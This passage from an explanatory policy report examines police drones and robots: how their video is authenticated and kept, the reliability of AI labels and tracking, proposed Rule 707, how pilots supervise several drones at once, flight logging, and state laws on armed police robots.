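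In October 2025, Iowa's Supreme Court accepted a similar copy, which an officer's body camera had made by filming a shop's surveillance monitor. The original file was unavailable. Casemine's *Retroactive Authentication of Bodycam-Captured Surveillance Video* explains that testimony later in the trial could make up for weak initial authentication. Officers could easily film a drone's live feed in the same way. Such a copy may save a case if the original is lost, but it has no telemetry, and its hash shows only that nobody has changed the body camera's file.

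Even an authentic recording can raise the question of whether the police were legally allowed to make it. In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, a Michigan township used a drone to photograph a family's land without a warrant because it suspected they were keeping scrap there. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the township could use the pictures in a zoning case even if the flights were an unlawful search. The ruling does not extend to criminal trials, where judges can exclude evidence from an unlawful search. New York's police require a warrant before a drone films somewhere people reasonably expect privacy, except in an emergency. The warrant and the reason for the flight therefore belong in the case file with the video.

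### Labels, enhanced images and 3D models

Software can add information that the camera never recorded. It may draw a box around an object and label it a gun, sharpen a blurred face, or build a 3D model of a street from hundreds of photographs. A hash can show that nobody has changed the result since the hash was computed, but not whether the result was accurate.

An object label is the software's estimate. The program gives each object a score and usually displays a label only if the score is above a chosen level. An object that scores 60 per cent as a gun would be labelled a gun if the level were 50 per cent, but would have no label if it were 80. A jury that saw only the finished video would not know how close the decision was. The police should keep the unlabelled video, the scores, the settings and the software version. They should also keep a record of the objects the software missed,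 since a defence expert may want to work out how often it makes mistakes.

Tracking creates a similar problem. New York's drones can use object recognition to follow a person or vehicle during a pursuit, under the pilot's supervision. If two similar white cars pass under a bridge, the software might follow the wrong one afterward. The video would look continuous, so the driver officers stopped would appear to have been in view since the crime. A log of when the software lost its target and found it again would help an expert notice the switch.

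Enhancement ranges from harmless to unreliable. An examiner who brightens a whole picture by a fixed amount can write down the setting, and another examiner can repeat it. AI programs that increase a picture's resolution often add detail that resembles their training examples. In 2024 a judge in King County, Washington, refused to admit a phone video that the defence in a murder trial had enhanced in this way. The jury could have mistaken the added detail for something the phone recorded. An officer can use such a picture as a lead, but lawyers should not present it to a jury as proof of whose face or which number plate was recorded.

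New York's police use drones to build 3D models, mainly to reconstruct crime scenes. The software finds the same points in many overlapping photographs and calculates each point's position. It needs a known distance or position to set the scale. A 2 per cent error in scale would turn a 50-metre distance into 51 metres, which might not matter for a map of a crash but could matter in a dispute over whether a witness had a clear view. The software may also fill gaps with smooth surfaces where the drone took no usable picture.

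For an expert to repeat a reconstruction, the police need to keep all the original photographs, including rejected ones, with the camera settings and telemetry. They also need to keep the measurements that set the scale, the software version, and a record of every manual correction. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard for handling digital evidence, calls a result repeatable if the same method and tools produce it again, and reproducible if different tools do. A result that different tools can't reproduce may depend on one program's assumptions.

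Cloud software makes both tests harder because the supplier may replace the program before the trial. A defence expert may then be able to test only the new version, which may no longer make the old one's mistakes. To prevent this, a department can require in its contract that the supplier keep old versions, or at least run them on request, until the cases that depend on them are over.

Federal rules require an expert witness to show that a method is reliable. They are less clear when an officer simply repeats a machine's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes an officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, testimony that no federal rule squarely forbids. An officer who reads out a drone's "gun" label could raise the same issue.

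The proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. The version the committee published in August 2025 would have applied the test for expert witnesses to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee voted eight to one to publish it, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought the rule premature, while others, including the ACLU, thought the problem was already affecting criminal trials.

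The committee did not send the rule forward in May 2026 but wrote a new draft. The draft covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to bring an expert who can explain how the system reached its result. The other side would receive notice before trial. Judges would consider whether anyone independent had tested the system, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output. A defence expert would need similar records to check an object label.

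The new draft rule would not cover ordinary drone video, because a camera's picture is not an expert opinion. It might not cover software's label on an obvious car either. The rule would matter most where jurors can't judge for themselves, such as when software identifies a small dark shape as a weapon.

Rule 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) already put its earliest possible start more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed Rule 707 or the deepfake rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

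Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes instead to extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that an officer could not repeat a machine's conclusion unless an exception applied. Judges already know the hearsay rules, but those rules were developed for human speakers, and an exception for routine records might admit a label merely because the software produces thousands of them every day. The revised Rule 707 would test the software's reliability more directly.

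### How long police keep the video

New York's police keep drone video for 39 months, and their lawyers can extend that period for a lawsuit, a subpoena or a request from the public. Records of a criminal investigation fall under separate rules and can be kept longer, depending on how the case ends.

San Francisco's draft order would divide recordings into two groups. Under San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), police would keep footage relevant to a criminal, civil or administrative matter for at least two years. They would delete footage with no value as evidence within 30 days. The draft calls this second group "public footage", a confusing name, since it does not mean that the public can see it. (A California appeal court has held that police drone video is not automatically exempt from public records requests, as McNabb (2024), in *Court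 Ruling on Police Drone Footage*, reported.)

Privacy is a strong argument for the 30-day limit. At San Francisco's early-2026 rate of about 700 flights a month, keeping all recordings for 39 months would create an archive of about 27,000 flights. A leak could expose all of it, and officers could search it for purposes nobody had approved when the drones took off.

Early deletion can seriously harm a defendant's case. Video that seems useless to the police may show another person leaving the scene or support an alibi. Police may not arrest anyone until months after a crime, and a defence lawyer can't request a recording before having a client. The draft order does not explain who decides that footage has no value as evidence, or how. In practice, an officer who already has a theory of the case could make that decision.

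The US constitution gives defendants limited protection when police delete a recording. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence, but that duty doesn't help if the recording no longer exists. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that destroying potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's right to due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A court probably wouldn't find bad faith if a department deleted video after 30 days under a published policy, even if the video could have cleared someone.

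The two interests conflict less than they seem to, because most flights never lead to a case. The police could automatically keep the full recording from every camera whenever a flight is linked to an arrest, an injury, a use of force or a complaint. That would prevent officers from saving only the minutes they find useful. The 30-day limit would still apply to other flights, such as one over a noisy party.

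To allow for late arrests, a department could keep the remaining video from flights to serious crimes for a year or more in a locked archive that officers can't browse. A judge could open it at the request of either side, and the system would log each search. The video could still leak, so keeping it would be hard to justify for minor calls.

When the police delete a recording, they should keep a small record of the flight's time, route and purpose, the video's hash, and who approved the deletion. The record would contain no pictures of anyone. A defendant could use it to learn that a drone had been overhead, and an auditor could check whether the police had deleted the video on schedule or shortly after someone asked for it. If another copy turned up later, perhaps on a supplier's backup server, the hash would show whether it was the same file.

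## Which functions run without a pilot, and how people supervise them

A police drone can take off, cross a city, circle a building and land again while its pilot touches the controls only a few times. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), a set of answers for police and fire departments, describes the usual drone-as-first-responder (DFR) mission as a "semi-autonomous" flight. The remote pilot remains legally responsible for the whole flight. To supervise it, the pilot also needs enough time and information to notice a mistake, and a way to stop the drone before the mistake does harm. Supervision is easy while the drone flies home over empty roofs, much harder when software is following one white car among many, and harder still when the pilot has three other drones in the air.

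### Avoiding obstacles and flying home

Obstacle avoidance automates only the smallest flying decisions. The pilot still chooses where the drone goes, but software slows it or steers it around anything in its way, using cameras or other sensors to measure the distance to nearby surfaces. New York's police list all-round obstacle avoidance for their Skydio drones and larger DJI models, but not for the DJI Avata, their small indoor drone. A pilot flies the Avata wearing video goggles, normally with a second person watching the aircraft.

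The sensors can miss a thin wire or a pane of glass. They can also stop the drone in front of a gap it could fit through. A pilot in a hurry may then turn the function off and forget to turn it back on.

Newer software plans the whole route. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026) describes a Skydio feature called Pathfinder, which steers the drone around buildings and hills to a chosen place and keeps it below the permitted height. Player and Stoltz both work on aviation rules for Skydio.

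Drones need a separate way to avoid helicopters and planes, which approach too fast for sensors designed to spot walls and trees. Police drones usually carry a receiver that picks up the position signals many crewed aircraft broadcast, and the drone's pilot has to move it out of the way. Aircraft that broadcast no signal do not appear on the pilot's screen. About 87 per cent of departments that apply for the FAA's standard waiver address this by flying low, generally under 200 feet, where they are unlikely to meet other aircraft. The remaining 13 per cent have equipment that can detect aircraft that are not broadcasting.

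A drone can also fly home by itself when its battery runs low or its connection fails. The software monitors the battery and signal, determines when to return and follows a route to a stored position. If a Skydio drone cannot land in its dock, it goes to a landing zone the department chose earlier. People therefore supervise mostly before take-off, by setting the landing places and the height of the return flight.

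Those settings can go out of date. The FAA warns pilots who launch from a moving vehicle to update them often, because the drone may meet new obstacles on the way back. If an officer launches a drone, drives half a mile and then loses the signal, the drone could also return to where the car was at launch.

### Preset routes and circling

For a preset route, a pilot marks a series of positions on a map and the drone flies between them. NYPD's policy gives the example of a drone that flies back and forth along a beach to look for dangerous conditions. The pilot watches the video and can take over the flying.

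A drone's planned route can become unsafe if, for example, a crane goes up or a crowd gathers on a beach that was empty that morning. Obstacle avoidance should keep the drone from hitting the crane, but the drone would keep flying over the crowd unless the pilot noticed. Many drones also have a geofence, a virtual boundary that the software will not let them cross, but it does not detect changes inside the approved area.

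New York's drones can also orbit a scene. The pilot chooses a point, and the software flies the drone around it with the camera facing inwards, so the pilot can study the picture instead of steering.

A drone circling a building cannot film every side at once, so its video can give a false sense that the police have the whole building covered. If a drone circles a house 50 metres away at 5 metres a second, each lap takes about a minute. The back door is out of sight for roughly half of that time, which is long enough for someone to leave unseen. The camera may also pass the neighbours' windows, and the pilot has to turn it away because the orbiting software has no information about which windows a warrant covers.

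Skydio plans to combine circling with a second task. *One Operator, Multiple Drones* (McNabb, 2025) describes a burglary call in which one operator could manage both an X10 that circles the building to watch the exits and a 10-inch indoor drone, the R10, that searches the rooms. However, an operator who is steering the R10 through a dark hallway is unlikely to notice that the X10 has lost sight of the back door.

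### Following a person or a car

The pilot selects a car on the screen, and software follows it. Many times a second, the software detects the objects in a new video frame and compares each one with the selected car's appearance and expected position. It treats the best match as the same car and moves the drone and camera to keep it in view. Each match depends on the previous one, so if the software switches to a similar car, it keeps following the wrong one.

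New York's February 2026 policy lets drones use object recognition to follow people and vehicles in a pursuit under the pilot's supervision, but does not define supervision. It does not require the pilot to check the target again after the software loses track of it, or forbid the pilot from flying another drone at the same time. Pilots must pass a federal knowledge test, practise in flight and in simulations, and show basic flying proficiency, but the policy's training rules do not mention tracking software.

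The drones have no built-in facial recognition, but officers can run a still image from the video through the department's separate facial recognition system to help identify a person the drone has followed.

An earlier draft of New York's policy stated that the drones did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department removed that statement from the final version after public commenters pointed out that neither term has a standard definition in the industry. The policy's list of changes does not date the removal, so it may have happened well before 2026.

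Software that recognises cars in video clearly counts as both AI and machine learning, although people disagree about the limits of both terms. Developers normally build it by training a program on thousands of labelled pictures, which is machine learning. Skydio makes the X10 drone that New York sends to emergency calls, and it advertises its flight software as AI. The department deleted a statement that was probably false, but did not replace it with a true one. The policy's plain description of object recognition is more useful to the public than either label, because people can learn from it what the drone can do.

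Neither New York's policy nor Skydio's announcement gives an error rate for following a target. Academic researchers compare tracking programs on shared collections of drone video. One of these, UAV123, dates from 2016 and contains 123 clips. Its score, out of 100, measures how closely the box a program draws fits the real target, averaged over the video. The best program in 2016 scored less than 50, and OSTrack, a program from 2022, scored about 71. A program can lose points for drawing a loose box around the right car, so the score does not measure how often it would follow the wrong one.

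A police department needs to know how often the software picks the right target after losing sight of it. Even a high success rate can be inadequate over a long chase. If the software were right 95 per cent of the time and lost sight of a car ten times under bridges or trees, the chance of still following the right car at the end would be about 60 per cent (0.95 to the power of ten). This assumes that the car is equally hard to find again each time and that nobody corrects a mistake.

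The pilot can do much better than 60 per cent by checking the car whenever the drone has lost track of it, perhaps by its number plate, a dent or a roof rack. Until the pilot has checked, he or she should tell officers on the ground that the drone may have the wrong car. Otherwise they could stop an innocent driver at gunpoint because of a match that no person had checked.

### Launching on an alert

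New York's police send drones to robberies, searches for missing people and alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. In a fully automatic system, software picks the available drone nearest the alert's location and launches it. A pilot can redirect the drone or call it back.

The most likely failure is that a drone flies to something that is not an emergency. New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that police had confirmed a shooting after only 8 to 20 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts in the months auditors sampled. Some of the other alerts may have been real shots that left no evidence, but many drones sent to these alerts would still have flown to fireworks, a backfiring engine or an empty street.

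Drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, leave their docks in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026), so there is little time to check an alert first. A pilot who had to approve each alert within that time could soon start approving them out of habit.

A department could instead let the drone take off automatically but keep its camera pointed at the horizon until a pilot has listened to the alert or read the emergency call. The drone would lose almost no time, and if it had taken off by mistake, the pilot could call it back before it filmed someone's garden.

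### One pilot, several drones

In September 2025, the FAA allowed the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department to have one pilot fly up to four Skydio X10 drones at once. In March 2026, it gave the same permission to 12 more police and sheriff's departments, including those in New York, San Francisco, Brookhaven and Redmond.

Police automate drone flights mainly to save staff. DroneXL (2026) reports that Las Vegas's police made more than 10,000 drone flights in 2025 and had 13 rooftop sites by September. If those flights were spread evenly over the 13 sites, each would have about two a day, so a separate pilot at every site would spend most of the shift waiting.

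Skydio's *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver* lists the main conditions for drone flights in Las Vegas. The drones can fly up to three miles away and 200 feet high, or higher if they stay within 50 feet of a structure. They need a parachute to fly over people. They can fly when visibility is as low as half a mile, but must stay clear of clouds. Skydio did not publish the conditions of the 12 newer approvals when it announced them.

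Skydio says the FAA has created a "streamlined process" for these approvals. But according to Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, FAA official John Meehan said at a conference in March that the agency was still reviewing police requests case by case, because suppliers' software and controls differ so much. The agency typically limits each pilot to about four drones, depending on the automation, the mission and what a person can handle. The department has to show that extra drones will not make a collision or an injury on the ground more likely, and that the pilot will still know what is happening as the workload rises.

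Police departments could easily misunderstand which waiver they have. The FAA's standard waiver for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) is written for one pilot per drone, as DroneXL (2026) explained in August. Skydio lists Las Vegas's permission under Part 107, the ordinary rule for small drones, while DroneXL's March article places the newer permissions under Part 91, which covers government aircraft. Under either rule, a department needs specific permission before one of its pilots can fly more than one drone at a time, at least until the planned Part 108 rule takes effect.

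The FAA has approved higher ratios for private companies. Its *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Skydio itself, which took effect in July, allows one pilot to fly up to 20 drones at once. The drones must follow planned routes within a site's boundaries. They may cross over people and moving vehicles that are not part of the operation, but may not hover over them or keep following them from above. A drone checking a fence needs much less attention than one chasing a suspect, so this waiver does not show that a police pilot could manage 20 emergency calls.

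### When the connection fails

If a drone loses its connection, the pilot can no longer supervise it, and it must rely on the instructions it already has. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Deus X Defense, a private company that can fly up to four drones per pilot, requires the drone to first follow a planned route to regain the connection. If that does not work immediately, the drone must carry out the emergency procedure that the company described in its application.

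Skydio's 20-drone waiver requires each drone to have a separate flight termination system that can bring it down safely inside the approved area if the main control system fails. Before every flight, the pilot must check that this system works. The control station must warn the pilot if a drone loses its connection or leaves its area. A fault in one drone must not interfere with the others.

These conditions apply to private companies, and police waivers may differ. Skydio says its drones automatically return after losing their connection and open a parachute if they go out of control. The pilot can also use Skydio's "Fleet Commands" to make every drone pause, descend or return with one click.

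A failure of the mobile network could disconnect all four of a pilot's drones at once. The one-click commands would not reach them, and they would have to fly home without help. Safeguards against one faulty drone may not cover this case. A department should test what happens when the whole group is disconnected, including whether two drones would try to use the same dock.

### How many machines one person can manage

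Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can manage. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, described it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). In its common form, the formula is:

FO = NT/IT + 1

FO is the fan-out. NT is the neglect time, or how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. IT is the interaction time, or how long the operator needs to correct its performance. Olsen and Goodrich originally used "interaction effort" instead of IT, because thinking about a robot takes effort even when the operator is not touching the controls.

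Imagine a drone on a calm flight that a pilot can leave alone for 60 seconds and that then needs 20 seconds of attention. During the 60 seconds, the pilot has time to help three other drones for 20 seconds each. Adding the original drone gives a total of four:

FO = 60/20 + 1 = 4

In a pursuit, the pilot might be able to look away for only 10 seconds before needing another 20 seconds to check the target and talk to officers:

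FO = 10/20 + 1 = 1.5

Rounded down to a whole number, this means one pursuit per pilot, with some time left over. These times are illustrative rather than measured, and the calm flight's ratio matches the FAA's usual limit only by coincidence.

The same numbers apply when a pilot's drones are doing different things. A calm drone takes up 20 seconds in every 80, or 25 per cent of the pilot's time, and a pursuit takes up 20 seconds in every 30, or about 67 per cent. Four calm drones therefore take up all of the pilot's time. If one begins a pursuit, the total rises to about 142 per cent, and the pilot can no longer supervise them all. One pursuit and one calm drone take up 92 per cent, which is just possible.

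This supports the police uses that Skydio describes. In one, a pilot watching a long incident sends a fresh drone to replace one with a low battery. In another, the pilot sends a second drone to a new call while the first flies home. In both, one drone needs close attention while the other is mostly travelling. Two pursuits at once would need about 133 per cent of the pilot's time.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that only one drone needs help at a time, but two may need it at once. While a pilot spends 20 seconds helping one drone, another flying at the X10's top speed could travel about 400 metres. The formula also leaves out the time a pilot takes to notice a problem and remember what each drone was doing.

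When Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell included these delays in a simulation for *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67 per cent. The largest delays arose because operators had not realised that an aircraft needed them. A 67 per cent reduction would cut the four drones in the calm example to little more than one, though modern software may do more to direct a pilot's attention.

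Player and Stoltz argue that Skydio's software keeps the work manageable by changing the pilot's job from hands-on flying to "orchestration". One screen shows a map of every drone and a live view from each, and the pilot can take control of any drone with a click. These features should shorten each intervention, but Skydio's announcement includes no measurements from working pilots. A department can time how long its own pilots take to notice and correct faults in a simulator. It can then set a limit below the FAA's, such as one drone in pursuit and one returning per pilot.

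### Attention and over-trust

People supervise a machine less carefully when it usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with volunteers in a simple flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

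The problem largely disappeared when monitoring was the volunteers' only task. If a police pilot has to watch several drones, talk on the radio and advise officers, reliable software could make the pilot less likely to notice the rare occasion when it follows the wrong person.

People sometimes keep trusting a robot after it makes a mistake. In a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot guided 26 people to a room, and for half of them it took a wrong turn or otherwise performed badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 people followed the robot, although it led them away from the door they had come in through. They had no training with the robot and may have assumed that the building's staff had programmed it for emergencies, so trained police pilots might behave differently.

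Both experiments suggest that telling a pilot to "supervise" is not enough. A department can insert false targets and lost connections into training flights without warning, so that pilots get used to catching failures. It can also make the software ask for confirmation after losing a target, and hide the software's guess until the pilot has looked at the picture. Too many requests would train pilots to click without looking, so the software should ask only when a mistake could affect someone.

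A second person can help if the two have different jobs, but adds little if each assumes the other is checking the target. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) for Enhanced Patrol, a private company, allowed up to six drones per pilot and required an "electronic observer" in the same operations centre. That person could watch the system that detects other aircraft while the pilot managed the drones. The FAA has since replaced this waiver. Police in Miami Beach already divide the work in a similar way, with a civilian flying the drone and an officer relaying information.

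### Driverless patrol cars

Raleigh, North Carolina, may extend automatic patrols from the air to the road. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the city's police were exploring driverless cars that would follow preset routes downtown and send live video to the department's crime centre. Police chief Rico Boyce has pitched the idea, but it remains a proposal.

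Police Chief Magazine's *AI on Patrol* imagines a larger role. In its example, an officer calls a driverless car to a scene and puts a suspect in the back. The car drives to the jail, where corrections officers are waiting, and then returns to patrol. Raleigh's proposal is a much smaller step because it involves only patrol and video, so nobody would be locked in a car without an officer present.

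Even on a preset route, the car must make far more decisions than a drone above the rooftops. Its sensors detect traffic, signals and pedestrians, and its software steers, brakes and decides when to give way. Driverless cars often fail by stopping when the software cannot find a safe way forward. Stopping is safer for a car than for a drone, but a stopped car can block the street. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that driverless taxis had repeatedly obstructed its crews.

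Staff at the crime centre could see a great deal through the car's cameras without being able to move it. Raleigh would need to decide who can stop the car, who can drive it out of an ambulance's way, and how quickly they must be able to do so. Federal aviation rules require a remote pilot for every police drone, but they do not apply to cars, so the city itself would have to name the person responsible.

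The city should also plan for people who approach the car. Someone running from an attacker may see a police car and expect an officer inside. If the car kept driving along its route, it would fail at the basic purpose of a patrol. A clearly marked button that connects the person to a dispatcher would help, provided that a dispatcher is always available.

### What a log needs to show

Video cannot show whether a person or the software chose what the machine did, because a drone turning left looks the same whether the pilot moved the stick or the software was following a car.

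Existing records only partly show which functions run without a pilot and how people supervise them. New York's police fill in a deployment form for every mission, and software adds the flight log automatically, but the policy does not require the form to show when an autonomous function was running. Departments with the FAA's standard police waiver must report incidents but do not have to send the agency regular flight reports. Skydio's 20-drone waiver requires a signed record of all maintenance, and a test flight after any software change that could noticeably affect how the drone flies. The pilot's screen must display each drone's position, speed and signal strength, but the waiver does not require a record of who or what chose each manoeuvre.

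The log should record each time an autonomous function starts or stops, and whether a person or the software caused the change. It should also name the pilot in control at that moment, because pilots can hand over a drone mid-flight. The person who signs a department's waiver is responsible to the FAA for the whole programme but does not have to be a pilot, according to Skydio's *What’s New in Part 91 BVLOS for Public Safety in 2026* (2026). The signature on the waiver therefore does not identify who supervised a particular flight.

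When one pilot operates several drones at once, the log must also record which drone's video was open on the pilot's main screen. For example, a pilot with two drones in the air might be using drone 1 to follow a white car.

| Time | Event on drone 1 | Chosen by | Pilot's main screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | Starts following a white car | Pilot | Drone 1 |
| 14:04:22 | Loses the car under a bridge | None | Drone 2 |
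| 14:04:25 | Starts following a white car beyond the bridge | Software | Drone 2 |
| 14:04:41 | Pilot opens the video | Pilot | Drone 1 |
| 14:04:47 | Pilot confirms the car | Pilot | Drone 1 |

Suppose officers stopped the wrong car. The video from drone 1 would be the same whether they stopped it at 14:04:35 or at 14:05. At 14:04:35, they would have been relying on a choice that no person had checked, and the pilot was looking at another drone. By 14:05, the pilot had looked at the car for six seconds and approved it.

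The log entry for the software's choice at 14:04:25 should include the match score, the other cars the software considered and any warning on the screen. An expert could then judge whether the pilot had enough information to catch the mistake. The log should also record both when a pilot sends a command and when the drone receives it. Otherwise, a pilot who pressed "stop" during a weak signal could appear to have done nothing.

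These log entries take up much less storage than the video, so a department could keep them for at least as long. The supplier has to build the log into its software before the flight, because nobody can reconstruct later which screen a pilot was watching.

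## Weapons on police robots and drones

A shot or an explosion cannot be undone, whereas a pilot who notices that tracking software is following the wrong car can warn officers before they stop the driver. American police have seldom used a robot to kill, but one company now offers schools drones that can ram a gunman or spray him with irritants. State laws on what police may do with such machines vary widely.

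### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire during a demonstration in downtown Dallas, killing five police officers and injuring nine other people (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). He then shot his way into a college building and took cover at the end of a hallway, where he held off the police for more than four hours, the Dallas Observer reported.

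Police chief David Brown decided to send in a robot carrying a pound of C4, a plastic explosive. Officers detonated it near Johnson, killing him. According to KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting*, Brown said he made the decision because negotiations had failed. He also said his officers had improvised the plan in 15 to 20 minutes. A journalist's request for the police records (Silverman, 2016, *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb*) identifies the robot as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, a bomb-disposal model. People steered the robot and set off the charge, so the case does not involve an autonomous weapon.

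Texas had no law on robots that use force, so the ordinary rules on deadly force applied. Broadly, police may use it when they have good reason to believe that someone poses a serious threat to the lives of officers or others. Johnson had just killed five people and was still armed. But those rules set no special standard for using a bomb and did not specify who had to approve it.

In Dallas, a grand jury examines every police shooting and decides whether to bring criminal charges. In January 2018, more than a year after the attack, the grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Its decision did not establish whether the police could have waited longer or tried tear gas. The authorities withheld the negotiation transcripts, ballistic reports and other evidence, according to KERA News (2018), so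 the public cannot check Brown's account that talking had failed.

### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

In 2022, San Francisco came close to giving its police written permission to kill suspects with robots, something Dallas police had improvised six years earlier. A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for its use. San Francisco's list included 12 working robots, which officers mostly used to defuse bombs or inspect dangerous places. AlterNet's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill criminal suspects* (2022) reports that police had never used any of them to attack anyone.

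On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. The police said they had no specific plan for such a robot and would need one only in a "rare and exceptional circumstance". The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned before the vote that police tend to start using equipment meant for extreme situations in everyday ones.

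After a public outcry, the board reversed its decision in early December and banned lethal use, at least "for the time being" (Common Dreams, 2022). Because the ban concerned deadly force, it did not clearly stop the police from fitting a robot with pepper spray or a stun weapon.

The San Francisco Police Department's 2026 draft drone order is stricter on this point, because it bars using drones "as a force option", whether or not the force could kill. The ban matters because the department also wants officers to treat a drone as "an extension of the member", and officers are allowed to use force. However, the draft does not define "force option", so a pilot who flew a drone at someone's face to make him drop a knife might not think of that as force.

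The drone order was still a proposal when *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) criticised it on 28 September. It would not apply to ground robots, so a ground robot with pepper spray could fall outside both the order and the 2022 ban on deadly force.

### State and federal law

Since 2018, federal law has prohibited anyone from flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without the FAA's permission. The term covers weapons that can readily cause death or serious injury, so it may not cover pepper spray. The law does not apply to ground robots.

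The Illinois General Assembly's *725 ILCS 167/18* (2023) has barred Illinois police since June 2023 from equipping a drone with a firearm, an irritant or "any other lethal or non-lethal weapon". It does not mention ground robots, so a department could arm one without violating the section. Minnesota also forbids its police to put weapons on drones.

In 2015, North Dakota lawmakers considered a bill to ban all weapons on police drones, but a late change limited the ban to lethal weapons. This left police free to arm drones with rubber bullets, Tasers and pepper spray, Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015) reported.

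North Dakota rewrote its rules ten years later. The Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) still bars police drones from carrying lethal weapons, but it allows a ground robot to use one in two situations. Police can use it on an object that might explode or that immediately threatens public safety or property. They can also use it on a person to prevent an imminent risk of death or serious injury, if an officer on the spot could lawfully use lethal force. In both situations a person must control the weapon remotely. Less-lethal weapons on drones or robots also need a human operator, but police can use them without an emergency. Before authorising any force, a department must adopt a policy that names who can approve it.

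Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against, and the governor signed it on 28 April 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1613* (2025). The final law is more permissive than some earlier drafts. One version would have barred lethal weapons on robots as well as drones. Another, in the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), would have required a supervisor's approval unless there was no time to get it. Police would also have had to report any deadly force by a machine to the attorney general within 24 hours and identify everyone involved in the decision. The final law requires a department to document why it deployed a lethally armed robot, but sets no deadline and does not require a report to the attorney general.

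The final law may also have a gap, because it defines a robot as a machine that operates at least partly autonomously. An officer steered the Dallas robot by remote control, so a similar machine in North Dakota might not count as a robot, and the limits on lethal weapons might not apply to it. A court could disagree, because the definition also mentions systems "capable of using force".

California's legislature tried to ban armed robots. CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024) describes a bill that would have made it an offence to build, sell or operate one, with fines of $100 to $2,000 and exemptions for groups such as defence contractors. The bill passed without a "no" vote, according to ACLU California Action (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because it would also have stopped police from using robots to deploy less-lethal force on armed suspects barricaded inside a building.

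A Massachusetts bill would have banned mounted weapons and stopped police from using robots to threaten or physically restrain people, according to Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*. It would also have required police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. The bill failed in the 2023–2024 session even though Boston Dynamics and the state's ACLU branch supported it, Governing reports.

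Some newer bills mainly target civilians. New York's S3133 (2025) carries penalties of $25,000 to $100,000, according to *New York law to ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, but exempts the police. A Montana proposal from the same period would have covered local police too, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3930* (2026) would extend the state's ban on armed drones to private operators. Any bill still pending in New York or Illinois will lapse when their new legislatures meet in January 2027.

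The EFF wants state lawmakers to ban armed police drones and robots. Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* on 30 November that many Americans are realising "there are no laws protecting them" from these machines. That is true of many places but not of Illinois. In June the EFF had argued that a good ban would cover both drones and ground robots, rule out all bodily harm, including less-lethal force, and stop police from buying armed machines. None of the state laws described here meets all three conditions.

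### What the makers have promised

Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They also promised to check customers' plans where possible. Nobody outside the companies enforces the pledge, although Boston Dynamics' contracts let it disable an armed Spot. Ghost Robotics did not sign. It had already built a robot dog that carries a rifle and marketed it to the military, according to the ACLU of South Dakota. The pledge does not cover older bomb-disposal robots like the one in Dallas.

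In June 2022, Rick Smith, the chief executive of Taser maker Axon, announced that the company was working on a drone with a stun weapon. The announcement came less than ten days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. According to Barrett (2022), Smith suggested installing the drones in school ceilings, in cases resembling smoke detectors, for a trained pilot to fly remotely.

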